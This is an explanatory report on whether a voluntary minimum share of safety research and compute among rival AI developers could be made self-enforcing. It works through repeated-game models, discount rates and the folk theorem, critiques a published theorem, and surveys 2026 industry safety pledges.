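# Repeated-game conditions for a self-enforcing safety effort floor among AI developers

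## A minimum share of safety effort and the temptation to undercut it

A safety effort floor is a minimum share of research labour and computing power that rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) each agree to devote to safety. Safety work includes making AI systems act as their developers intend (alignment), guarding them against misuse and theft, and testing them for dangerous abilities. A developer that assigns a larger share of its staff and chips to this work than its rivals do has less left for making its models more capable, so it may fall behind. If every developer fears this, they may all do less safety work than they would like.

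Unless a government enforced the agreement, the floor would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no developer would gain by breaking it, given how the others would respond. Economists study such agreements, notably those among price-fixing firms, with the theory of repeated games, which models parties who face the same choice again and again. The analysis starts with a single round, where a breach, which is spending less than the floor while the others keep to it, is most tempting because nobody can respond to it.

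### What the floor would count

Research labour includes both human researchers and AI systems that write code and run experiments. A floor on headcount alone would be misleading, because a developer could move a hundred people to safety while putting thousands of AI agents to work on capabilities. These AI systems also run on computing power (compute), so an agreement would need a rule against counting their work as both labour and compute.

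Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the necessary accounts. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research took about 12%. The 6% is Anthropic's estimate for one week, based on its own definition of safety work, and the company did not promise to maintain that share.

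A developer's measured safety share could depend heavily on how safety effort is defined. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute. If monitoring counts as safety effort, a developer with that overhead already devotes about a sixth of its total compute for the monitored work to safety (20 parts in 120), even if it adds no alignment researchers. Excluding monitoring would give the developer no credit for a substantial precaution.

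A floor is easily confused with a pause, a release standard or a speed limit. Under a pause, developers stop training or developing models for a time. Anthropic has described a version in which several leading developers, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions and check that the others have stopped. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the legal difficulties of that version. A release standard bars a developer from releasing a finished model until it passes certain tests, regardless of how much the developer spent on getting it to pass. A speed limit restricts the rate of progress, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one.

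Under a floor, by contrast, developers may train and release what they like, as long as they divide their resources as agreed. A floor slows capability work only indirectly. A developer that keeps to a 10% floor and doubles its total resources also doubles what it spends on capabilities. Spending also doesn't guarantee results, since a company can fill its quota with poor research. A floor is attractive because it is a single number, which developers can negotiate and raise in small steps.

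### What developers had promised by December 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for holding capability growth to the speed of safety progress, which he called pacing, instead of racing, or developing at full speed. He added that pacing did not mean halting. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to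 the first step.

The CEOs of rival companies endorsed the essay within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all approved, though Hassabis said the details needed working through. Altman went furthest, saying OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

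Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They accepted four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. They also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

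Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. He also described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, listed these actions:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable.
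- It has put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens who had already moved.
- It has restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve.

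Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day waiting period drew the sharpest criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, contrasted it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier developer, and objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors would do the same.

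Amodei's three steps and five legislative principles, the list of Anthropic's actions, and the Accord's four layers do not set a minimum share of labour or compute for safety. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no figure. The transfer of 100 staff is given without a total from which to calculate a share. The pacing principle is closer in spirit to a minimum share, since it would block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards, but it depends on what a developer has achieved, regardless of how much effort that took.

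A floor is thus a hypothetical addition to the 2026 pledges. Developers could negotiate it in the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*), although antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to.

### Two developers and one period

A small example shows why a promise alone might not hold. Two equally placed developers choose the percentages of their resources, s₁ and s₂, that go to safety. Over one period, say a quarter of a year, the first developer earns

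s₁ + s₂ − 0.1 × s₁²

and the second earns the same sum less 0.1 × s₂². Each percentage point of safety effort, whoever makes it, brings one unit of benefit to both companies. A serious accident at either would hurt the whole industry, and each can use safety methods that the other publishes. The cost falls only on the company that makes the effort. It rises with the square of the share because a developer gives up its least useful capability work first and then has to cut into better projects. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers keep the arithmetic simple; they are not estimates of any real company's costs.

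A developer that considers only its own earnings stops at 5% safety effort. The fifth point costs it 0.9 units and brings in 1, while the sixth costs 1.1 and still brings in 1. The slope of its earnings with respect to its own share is 1 − 0.2s₁, which is zero at s₁ = 5. This slope does not depend on the rival's share, so 5% is the best choice whatever the rival does.

The two companies could instead choose together to maximize their combined earnings. Each point brings 2 units in total, one to each company. The tenth point is worth adding because it costs 1.9, but the eleventh costs 2.1. Both do best at 10%, so this is the floor they would want to agree on.

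Four payoffs follow, one for each situation in which a developer can find itself:

- C, when both keep the floor: 10 + 10 − 10 = 10
- D, when it alone breaches and drops to 5%: 5 + 10 − 2.5 = 12.5
- N, when there is no floor and both spend 5%: 5 + 5 − 2.5 = 7.5
- S, when it complies and its rival breaches: 10 + 5 − 10 = 5

| | Rival spends 10% | Rival spends 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends 10% | C = 10 | S = 5 |
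| Developer spends 5% | D = 12.5 | N = 7.5 |

In either column, the developer earns 2.5 more by spending 5%. If the rival complies, breaching raises the developer's earnings from 10 to 12.5, and if the rival breaches, breaching too raises them from 5 to 7.5. The rival reasons the same way, so both earn 7.5 when each could have earned 10 if both had complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both stayed silent. Taking turns at breaching would also earn them less than complying, since a breacher and a compliant rival earn 17.5 in total, while two compliant developers earn 20.

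Signing an agreement does not change these numbers. A developer can also gain from a small breach: slipping from 10% to 8% brings it 1.6 units, nearly two thirds of the gain from a full breach, although the shortfall is only two fifths as large.

### When each would comply if the other did

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the problem early, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety even where they would prefer lower risks, which makes responsible development a collective action problem. They named five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which correspond to the payoffs above. Companies cooperate more readily when mutual compliance is worth a lot (a high C), when a breach adds little to it (D close to C), when a company that complies alone loses little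 (S close to N), and when the outcome without cooperation is bad for everyone (a low N). The fifth condition, trust, is not in the table because it concerns what each company believes about the other.

In a one-period prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will comply still earns more by breaching. Trust matters in an assurance game, where each party prefers to comply if the other does. Suppose that a developer that breaches against a compliant rival also loses 3 units, because staff resign in protest or because its leaders care about safety for its own sake. D then falls from 12.5 to 9.5, below the 10 it would earn by complying. Both developers staying at 10% is now stable, since neither gains by departing from it alone. Both staying at 5% is also stable, because complying alone still yields only 5. Which outcome occurs depends on what each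 developer expects the other to do. With these numbers, a developer should comply only if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above five in six.

Some of what developers have said fits the assurance game. Felstead quoted a 2026 statement by Anthropic that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Such statements are weak evidence. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, since it gains whenever its rival believes it and complies. Past behaviour is also inconclusive. Felstead recalled that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead attributed this to doubt that others would follow, which would fit an assurance game with too little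 trust, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would have behaved the same way.

The prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for testing an agreement, because arrangements that remove the gain from breaching in that game will also hold where the temptation is weaker. Askell and colleagues made a similar choice when they assumed, as a worst case, that companies are driven only by profit. They did not find this assumption plausible, and they warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

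### What the example leaves out

The example's largest omission is direct rivalry for customers. It assumes that a company never suffers from its rival's success and cuts safety only to save on cost. Real developers sell competing products, and one that diverts resources from safety may take business from the other. Suppose that for each percentage point by which one company's share falls below its rival's, half a unit of earnings passes to it from the rival. Acting alone, each company would now choose 2.5%. The best joint choice remains 10%, because these transfers don't change the companies' combined earnings. A company that breaches alone now gains 5.625 units instead of 2.5, and the one that still complies ends up with a loss of 1.25. But without a floor, each company now earns only 4.375 units instead of 7.5, so rivalry increases both the value of an agreement and the temptation to break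 it.

The strength of this rivalry in AI is uncertain. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first, through patents, secrecy, customers' reluctance to switch, and early access to scarce talent and hardware. They conceded that the advantage may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If moving first brings little advantage, developers gain little from the time they save by skimping on safety.

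The calculation also leaves out the public. The 10% floor is best for the two developers, but people who never use their products would benefit from fewer accidents too. If each point of safety effort brought one further unit to outsiders, the best share for everyone together would be 15%. Developers can therefore fully comply with a floor they chose themselves even when it is too low for society as a whole.

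The two companies are also alike, and there is no third developer outside the agreement. Each period starts afresh, so a company that breaches the agreement earns more for one period but gains no lasting lead in capability.

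## How repeated dealings can make the floor self-enforcing

Rival developers reallocate their resources every quarter, so each can base its next choice on what the other has just done. The simplest strategy of this kind is the grim trigger, in which each developer keeps to the floor until a breach is detected, then abandons it permanently. In the running example, both developers spend 10% on safety until one spends less, and from the next quarter on, both spend 5%.

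### What a breach costs

This threat works only if developers care enough about later quarters. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 next quarter counts as 8 now, and a payoff of 10 the quarter after counts as 6.4.

A developer that keeps the floor alongside a compliant rival earns C in every period. With discounting, its earnings add up to

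C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A developer that breaches now earns D once. From the next period its rival spends 5%, and because 5% is also the best reply to that, the breacher earns N from then on:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Complying pays at least as well when

C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(D − N) ≥ D − C, and dividing by D − N, which is positive, leaves

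δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With C = 10, D = 12.5 and N = 7.5, the threshold is 2.5 / 5, or 0.5. A breach brings 2.5 extra units once and reduces the payoff by 2.5 units in every later period, so the floor holds only if the developer gives all later periods together at least as much weight as the present one. At δ = 0.8, complying is worth 50 and breaching 42.5. At δ = 0.4, complying is worth 16.7 and breaching 17.5, so the floor does not hold. Waiting for a better moment to breach doesn't help, since the developer faces the same comparison in every period.

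The threshold depends on the payoffs. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI system, each player earns 30 if both cooperate, 17 if both defect, and 37 for defecting alone. The same formula gives a threshold of 7/20, or 0.35.

The threshold can also be impossible to meet. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player earns 1 per round if both develop safely, 2 if both develop unsafely, and 2.4 for being the only unsafe one. The formula then gives a threshold of 3.5, but a discount factor cannot exceed 1. If each round stood alone, players would have no reason to want a floor. They benefit from agreeing on safety only because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Always playing safe earns a total of 59, while always playing unsafe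 earns 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss, so mutual safety is better only if the risk is above about 13%. Developers who think accidents are less likely or less severe than that would be better off without the agreement, however patient they are.

A threat deters only if the rival would want to carry it out. Grim trigger meets this test because once both developers expect 5% from each other, neither can do better than spending 5%. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it whatever has happened so far, including a breach. A threat to cut safety spending to zero would be harder to believe, because a punisher facing a breacher who spends 5% would earn 5 units per quarter by spending nothing and 7.5 by spending 5%.

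### A lower floor for less patient developers

Developers with a δ below 0.5 can't keep a 10% floor, but they may be able to keep a lower one. Let the floor be f%, somewhere between 5 and 10. Each developer earns 2f − 0.1f² when both comply, and a lone breacher earns f + 2.5. The gain from breaching, D − C, works out at 0.1 × (f − 5)², while D − N is f − 5. The threshold is therefore 0.1 × (f − 5), and the highest floor that grim trigger can support is

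5% × (1 + 2δ), up to the 10% that both developers like best.

| δ | Highest lasting floor | Each developer's earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 9.6 |
| 0.5 or more | 10% | 10 |

At δ = 0.2, developers give next quarter's earnings only a fifth of the weight of this quarter's. They can still keep a 7% floor, and doing so gains them 1.6 of the 2.5 extra units that a 10% floor would bring.

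For any δ above zero, some floor above 5% is self-enforcing. A developer acting alone earns the most at 5%, and earnings are nearly flat around that peak, so moving slightly above it reduces its earnings very little. Each point of extra effort by the rival, however, adds a full unit to the developer's earnings. If the floor is x points above 5%, a breach gains 0.1x² and the agreement is worth x − 0.1x² per quarter. At x = 1, the breach gains 0.1 and the agreement is worth 0.9; at x = 0.1, the figures are 0.001 and 0.099. As x shrinks, the gain from a breach falls with the square of x, while the value of the agreement falls roughly in proportion to x, so at a small enough x the agreement's discounted future value exceeds the gain from a breach.

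An all-or-nothing agreement lacks this flexibility. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma with only two actions, in which players defect in every period if δ is below one half. Once δ reaches one half, there are many other equilibria, including one in which both players cooperate until someone defects. Two developers who could choose only between 5% and 10% would be in the same position. A negotiator who doubts the parties' patience should therefore try a lower floor before concluding that no agreement can last.

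The gradual result depends on costs that rise smoothly from 5%. Suppose taking part in the agreement also costs each developer 0.2 units a quarter in reporting and inspection, which a breacher saves. The gain from breaching is then at least 0.2, even for a tiny increase in safety effort, and no floor lasts if δ is below about 0.28.

Direct rivalry for customers also lowers the floor that impatient developers can keep. In the earlier variant with such rivalry, developers without an agreement spend 2.5%. At δ = 0.2, the highest lasting floor in that variant is 5.5% instead of 7%. A 10% floor still needs a δ of 0.5, because rivalry raises the gain from breaching and the value of the agreement in the same proportion.

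### The folk theorem

The running example is a small case of the folk theorem, a family of results about which outcomes can last when players meet repeatedly. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), several game theorists conjectured in the 1950s that players of a prisoner's dilemma could cooperate if the game went on long enough. This folklore gave the theorem its name, and Aumann published a precise and general version in 1959. He assumed that players cared only about their average earnings over an infinite future, with no discounting.

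Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, allowed for players who discount the future. As Fudenberg and Maskin restate his result, players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they would get in some equilibrium of the one-period game. They can do this in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by threatening to return to the one-period equilibrium for good, which is the grim trigger argument applied to games in general.

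In the running example, both developers spend 5% in the one-period equilibrium and earn 7.5 each, so Friedman's result covers every arrangement in which each earns more than 7.5. Equal floors qualify if they are above 5% and below 15%. At 15%, the cost of compliance brings both developers back down to 7.5. At δ = 0.8, for instance, grim trigger would support a 13% floor, although each developer would earn only 9.1, the same as at 7%. The 10% cap in the formula therefore reflects what the developers want, and patient developers could keep to a floor closer to the one that suits the public.

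Unequal floors can also be self-enforcing, but they depend on the patience of the developer that gets less from the agreement. If one developer spends 8% and the other 10%, they earn 11.6 and 8 respectively. The one spending 10% would lose little if the agreement collapsed, so it complies only if its δ is at least 0.83, while the other needs a δ of at least 0.18.

Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to a wider range of outcomes. They proved that in any two-player game, every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax level can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can. If developers can choose any share, the worst that one can do to the other is to spend nothing on safety. The other's best response is still 5%, which earns it 2.5, so 2.5 is the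 minmax payoff. With three or more players, the proof also requires enough variety in the possible payoffs for the players to reward each punisher separately.

The wider range comes from temporary punishments that are harsher than a return to 5%, and some of the additional outcomes are bad. If both developers spent 2%, each would earn 3.6. This is above 2.5, so very patient developers could keep spending 2% indefinitely, each deterred by the punishment that would follow if it spent more. Repetition can therefore support either more or less safety effort than a single period would produce.

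### The premises

These results assume that the game has no known final period, that players observe each other's actions, that they are patient enough, and that the game stays the same.

A grim trigger can't sustain the floor if the developers know when the agreement will end. Suppose it expires after eight quarters. In the eighth, nobody can punish a breach, so both developers spend 5%. They know this in the seventh, so a breach then has no further consequences, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. If the agreement could instead end in any quarter, this reasoning doesn't apply. The developers are less patient, but they always have some chance of a next quarter in which they could lose the benefits of the floor.

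Fudenberg and Maskin also showed how cooperation could survive a fixed end date if players are slightly unsure about each other. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is committed to keeping the floor as long as everyone else does, even in the last period. A developer that breaches early loses the chance of many good quarters with such a rival. With the payoffs of the running example and no discounting, their argument implies that even a purely self-interested developer would keep the floor while 30 or more quarters remained. At a 25% chance, 12 quarters would be enough. A reputation for keeping one's word can therefore substitute for an open-ended agreement, though only a strong reputation would help with an agreement of two or three years.

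The grim trigger calculation also assumes that each developer learns its rival's true safety share before choosing its own for the next period. A yearly report, or an estimate that can be wrong, would weaken the threat. The folk theorem guarantees only that some level of patience δ below 1 is high enough, and finding the minimum requires a calculation like the one above.

The premise that fits AI development worst is that the game stays the same, since a lead in capability may last beyond the quarter in which a developer gains it. Game theorists have proved versions of the folk theorem for stochastic games, in which players' actions change the payoffs they will face later. But Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, point out that these versions assume that the long run doesn't depend much on the starting point, which excludes many games with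 irreversible moves. They constructed a two-player example of such a game in which one player can earn up to a half per period at certain discount factors and nothing at the others, and both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1. Greater patience therefore doesn't steadily widen the range of outcomes in that game, although the standard theorem would lead one to expect it to.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities accumulate while a shared safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster stays below a ceiling, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing. This condition doesn't depend on the discount rate if the risk is the same however far the firms have exceeded the threshold and their profits grow exponentially with capability. In that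 case, if the risk were too low to sustain pacing, making the firms more patient wouldn't help.

### Many equilibria and no prediction

The folk theorem identifies outcomes that could last but doesn't predict which one will occur. Rasmusen (1992) summarizes it as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Having no floor is always one of them. A developer that expects its rival to spend 5% in every quarter, whatever happens, does best by spending 5% too, however patient it is. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, even though both firms generally prefer pacing there.

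Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. Suppose two developers each choose between the grim trigger with a 10% floor and spending 5% every quarter. At δ = 0.8, the grim trigger earns a total of 50 against a rival that also uses it and 35 against one that always spends 5%. Always spending 5% earns 42.5 and 37.5 against the same rivals, respectively. The grim trigger is the better choice if the chance that the rival has adopted it is at least 25%. In this example the required chance is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 50% at δ = 2/3 and 100% at δ = 0.5. A developer that only just meets the patience condition must therefore be certain that its rival has adopted the grim trigger, so a workable agreement needs developers to be more patient than the condition requires.

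Talking can supply some of that confidence. A promise to comply changes nothing in a one-period prisoner's dilemma. But when compliance is one of several equilibria, a developer that believes its rival's promise to comply has a reason to comply too, which gives the rival a reason to keep its promise. The standards body and regular safety meetings that AI companies planned in 2026 could help build this confidence even without the power to punish.

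Developers must also settle on a particular number, and they might do so through what Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to pick because it stands out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts that Schelling tried out games on his students and colleagues in which two people win only if they make the same choice without talking. When asked to name any positive whole number in such a game, most people choose 1. A round figure such as 10%, or a share that one developer has already published, might stand out in the same way, though its prominence would have little to do with how much safety work the technology requires.

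Announcing a floor or choosing a prominent number cannot make developers keep to it if the floor fails the patience condition. If two developers with a δ of 0.2 announced a 10% floor, each would gain 2.5 units by breaching at once and lose future earnings with a present value of only 0.625 units. A 7% floor would last, but it might be harder to agree on because the number doesn't stand out.

### A theorem for AI developers

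Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applied repeated-game theory directly to companies and countries competing to build artificial general intelligence. In each period of his model, a developer chooses whether to cooperate or defect, how much of its compute to commit, and whether to share information. Shared information adds to a pool of knowledge that benefits everyone. Theorem 1 of the paper states that there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every developer always cooperates and shares, as long as three conditions hold:

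- Network effects dominate: β > γ + ξ/μ
- Verification is affordable: θ ≤ μβ/δ
- Punishments are credible: ξ ≥ λα/δ

In the proof sketch, the payoff is μβ from cooperating (C in this report), λα from defecting (D) and ξ from punishment (N).

The conditions remove the dilemma that the theorem is meant to solve. Since the coefficients are positive, multiplying the network-effects condition by μ gives μβ > ξ. The punishment condition implies that ξ > λα, because δ < 1. Cooperating therefore has a higher payoff (μβ) than defecting (λα) within a single period, so developers need no threat to cooperate. The punishment payoff (ξ) is also higher than the payoff from defecting. Young describes ξ as a security loss, so the intended payoff may be −ξ. Even with that correction, cooperating would have a higher payoff than defecting.

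The model's equations also support this. In the model, sharing information speeds up a developer's own progress, adds to a pool from which it benefits, and has no downside for it. The choice between cooperating and defecting doesn't appear in the equations for capability, knowledge, audits or payoffs, so defecting brings no gain that a punishment would have to outweigh.

The proof sketch also mixes two different punishments. It starts from the grim trigger formula, δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), but then justifies the punishment condition with δ(C − N) ≥ D − C, which is the test for a one-period punishment. In the running example, the grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5, while a one-period punishment requires a δ of 1, which no developer that discounts the future would have. Young calls the punishment condition a test of credibility, but it concerns only how severe the punishment is. Subgame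 perfection also requires that the punishers be willing to carry it out, and the sketch doesn't calculate what punishing would cost them.

Other assumptions in the paper conflict with the theorem behind the proof. Young relies on Fudenberg and Maskin's result for actions that everyone observes, but assumes that only selected developers are audited and that an audit catches a defector only 80% of the time. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work showing that equilibria can behave differently when players can't observe each other's moves directly. The theorem also assumes that players repeat one fixed game, but in Young's model capability and shared knowledge build up and new developers keep arriving. A single constant such as μβ therefore can't represent what a developer earns in every period.

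The theorem thus offers little support for a floor where developers are tempted to breach it, but Young's practical proposals don't depend on the proof. He suggests that members of a consortium share their models' weights and training checkpoints, and that a member lose access within 72 hours of a verified breach. In the running example, if losing access reduced a breacher's payoff from 7.5 to 6.5 in every quarter after the agreement collapsed, the δ needed for a 10% floor would fall from 0.5 to about 0.42.

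## How much the future must count

In the running example, the grim trigger can sustain a 10% floor only if developers give the next period at least half the weight of the present one. Impatience alone would rarely lead a developer to discount the future so steeply. But the weight also depends on the chance that the rivalry ends before later payoffs arrive and on how fast the stakes grow.

### What goes into the discount rate

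Three yearly rates determine the weight of a later payoff. Time preference, r, is the rate at which a developer discounts a payoff it is sure to receive, for instance because its investors require a return. The second rate, h, describes how soon the rivalry is likely to end: at h = 0.5 it lasts two years on average and has a 39% chance of ending within one. The third, γ, is the growth rate of the stakes, with all four payoffs (C, D, N and S) rising together. The weight of a payoff t years away is the product of the three effects:

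e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) × e^(γt) = e^(−(r + h − γ)t)

The effective discount rate is therefore ρ = r + h − γ, and the discount factor over a period of Δ years is δ = e^(−ρΔ). If developers reconsider their safety shares every six months, Δ = 0.5. The rates in this table are illustrative.

| | r | h | γ | ρ | δ | Highest lasting floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 10% |
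| Impatient case | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.37 | 8.7% |

The impatient developers expect their rivalry to last only eight months on average, but they lose little. At 8.7%, each earns 9.8 units per period instead of 10.

A 10% floor holds only if ρ is about 1.39 or less. If time preference were the only reason to discount, a developer at that limit would value a dollar due in a year at 25 cents. Few companies face a cost of capital anywhere near that high. A high chance that the rivalry ends soon is a more likely reason for the floor to fail.

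Fast growth has the opposite effect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months earlier, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus. If the stakes grew at that pace, γ would be about 1.5, and ρ in the patient case would fall to −0.8. Later payoffs would then count for more than present ones, and no one-time gain could justify losing them. But that pace would more than quadruple revenue every year, so it can't last long. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this possibility in their model of pacing by assuming that firms' discount rate exceeds the growth rate of their profits.

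In their model, γ can also depend on the agreement. In one numerical example, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace. A safety effort floor that held back capabilities would similarly slow the growth of the stakes for developers that kept to it, and so make the future count for less.

### Four ways for a rivalry to end

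Adding h to the discount rate is correct only if breaching doesn't affect how a developer fares after the game ends. This is roughly true of some endings.

Regulation is the simplest case. Suppose a law imposes a 10% floor on everyone. Once it takes effect, both developers earn 10 whatever they did before, so the punishment for an earlier breach stops. If developers expect such a law in a year on average, h rises by 1, and the highest lasting floor in the patient case falls from 10% to 9.7%. The prospect of legislation can slightly weaken a voluntary floor that developers adopt as a stopgap. Lawmakers could offset this by more strictly inspecting companies with a record of breaches.

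A takeover ends the rivalry if one developer buys the other, and it may end the agreement if a new owner doesn't want to keep it. A buyer that paid mainly for capability would also reward a breach made before the sale. A hostile takeover of Anthropic would be difficult. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives a company formed by its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board.

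The rivalry could also end with a decisive lead, after which nothing the losing developer does matters much to the winner. If safety spending did not affect a developer's chance of winning, the prize would add equally to the value of complying and of breaching, and the prospect of a decisive lead would matter only because it shortens the horizon. If spending less on safety improved a developer's chance, a breach would bring an additional reward. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to artificial general intelligence as nearly winner-takes-all, finds that verifying research slows the race during development but brings instability in a final "breakout" stage. A developer about to break out has little reason to fear what its rival will do next.

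The risk of catastrophe lowers the highest lasting floor if the developers can't affect it, but can raise that floor if the risk comes from falling below it. In the impatient case, adding a 17% chance every half-year of a disaster that ends both companies' earnings, whatever the developers do, reduces the discount factor from 0.37 to 0.31 and the highest lasting floor from 8.7% to 8.1%. If the extra 17% instead applies only in half-years when at least one developer is below the floor, a breach still brings 2.5 units at once, but the agreement then collapses and exposes the breacher to the added risk in every later period. That is just enough to make a 10% floor self-enforcing for these developers.

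Amodei takes the second view of the risk. In his November essay he argued that the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejected the idea that developing it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. This view can discourage a developer from breaching the floor only if the developer believes its own safety spending changes the risk appreciably. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible or disaster is unavoidable has no such reason to comply.

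Fudenberg and Koh's model makes the comparison precise. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Racing instead of pacing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of both firms' profits. It also exposes them to a disaster hazard, λ. If λ is constant, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

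λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Time preference does not affect the result because growth and hazard both enter the effective discount rate, and r is the same on each path. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing is sustainable once the hazard reaches 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds 1. If the hazard instead rises as the gap between capabilities and safety widens, patience does matter, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of the race.

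An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology and disappears when development stops. In their later model, a system that has gotten ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. A breach would then keep shortening the developer's own expected future for some time after it returned to compliance.

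### Known and uncertain endings

If the developers know which period is the last, the floor fails in that period, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first, as in the earlier example of an agreement that expires after eight quarters. This reasoning, called backward induction, applies however distant the end is and however patient the developers are.

Uncertainty about when the agreement will end doesn't sustain compliance if everyone knows the latest possible date. Suppose the agreement might collapse at any time but will certainly be over by the end of 2030. Nobody would comply in the second half of 2030, so nobody would comply in the half-year before that, and so on back to the start. Without a known latest date, this backward induction has no starting point, but further periods must still be likely enough to make compliance worthwhile. With no time preference and no growth,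 a 10% floor requires at least a 50% chance after every half-year that another will follow.

The induction also requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge, meaning that each developer knows the number, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this condition can make cooperation possible. Two developers with private estimates of when their rivalry would end might lack such common knowledge.

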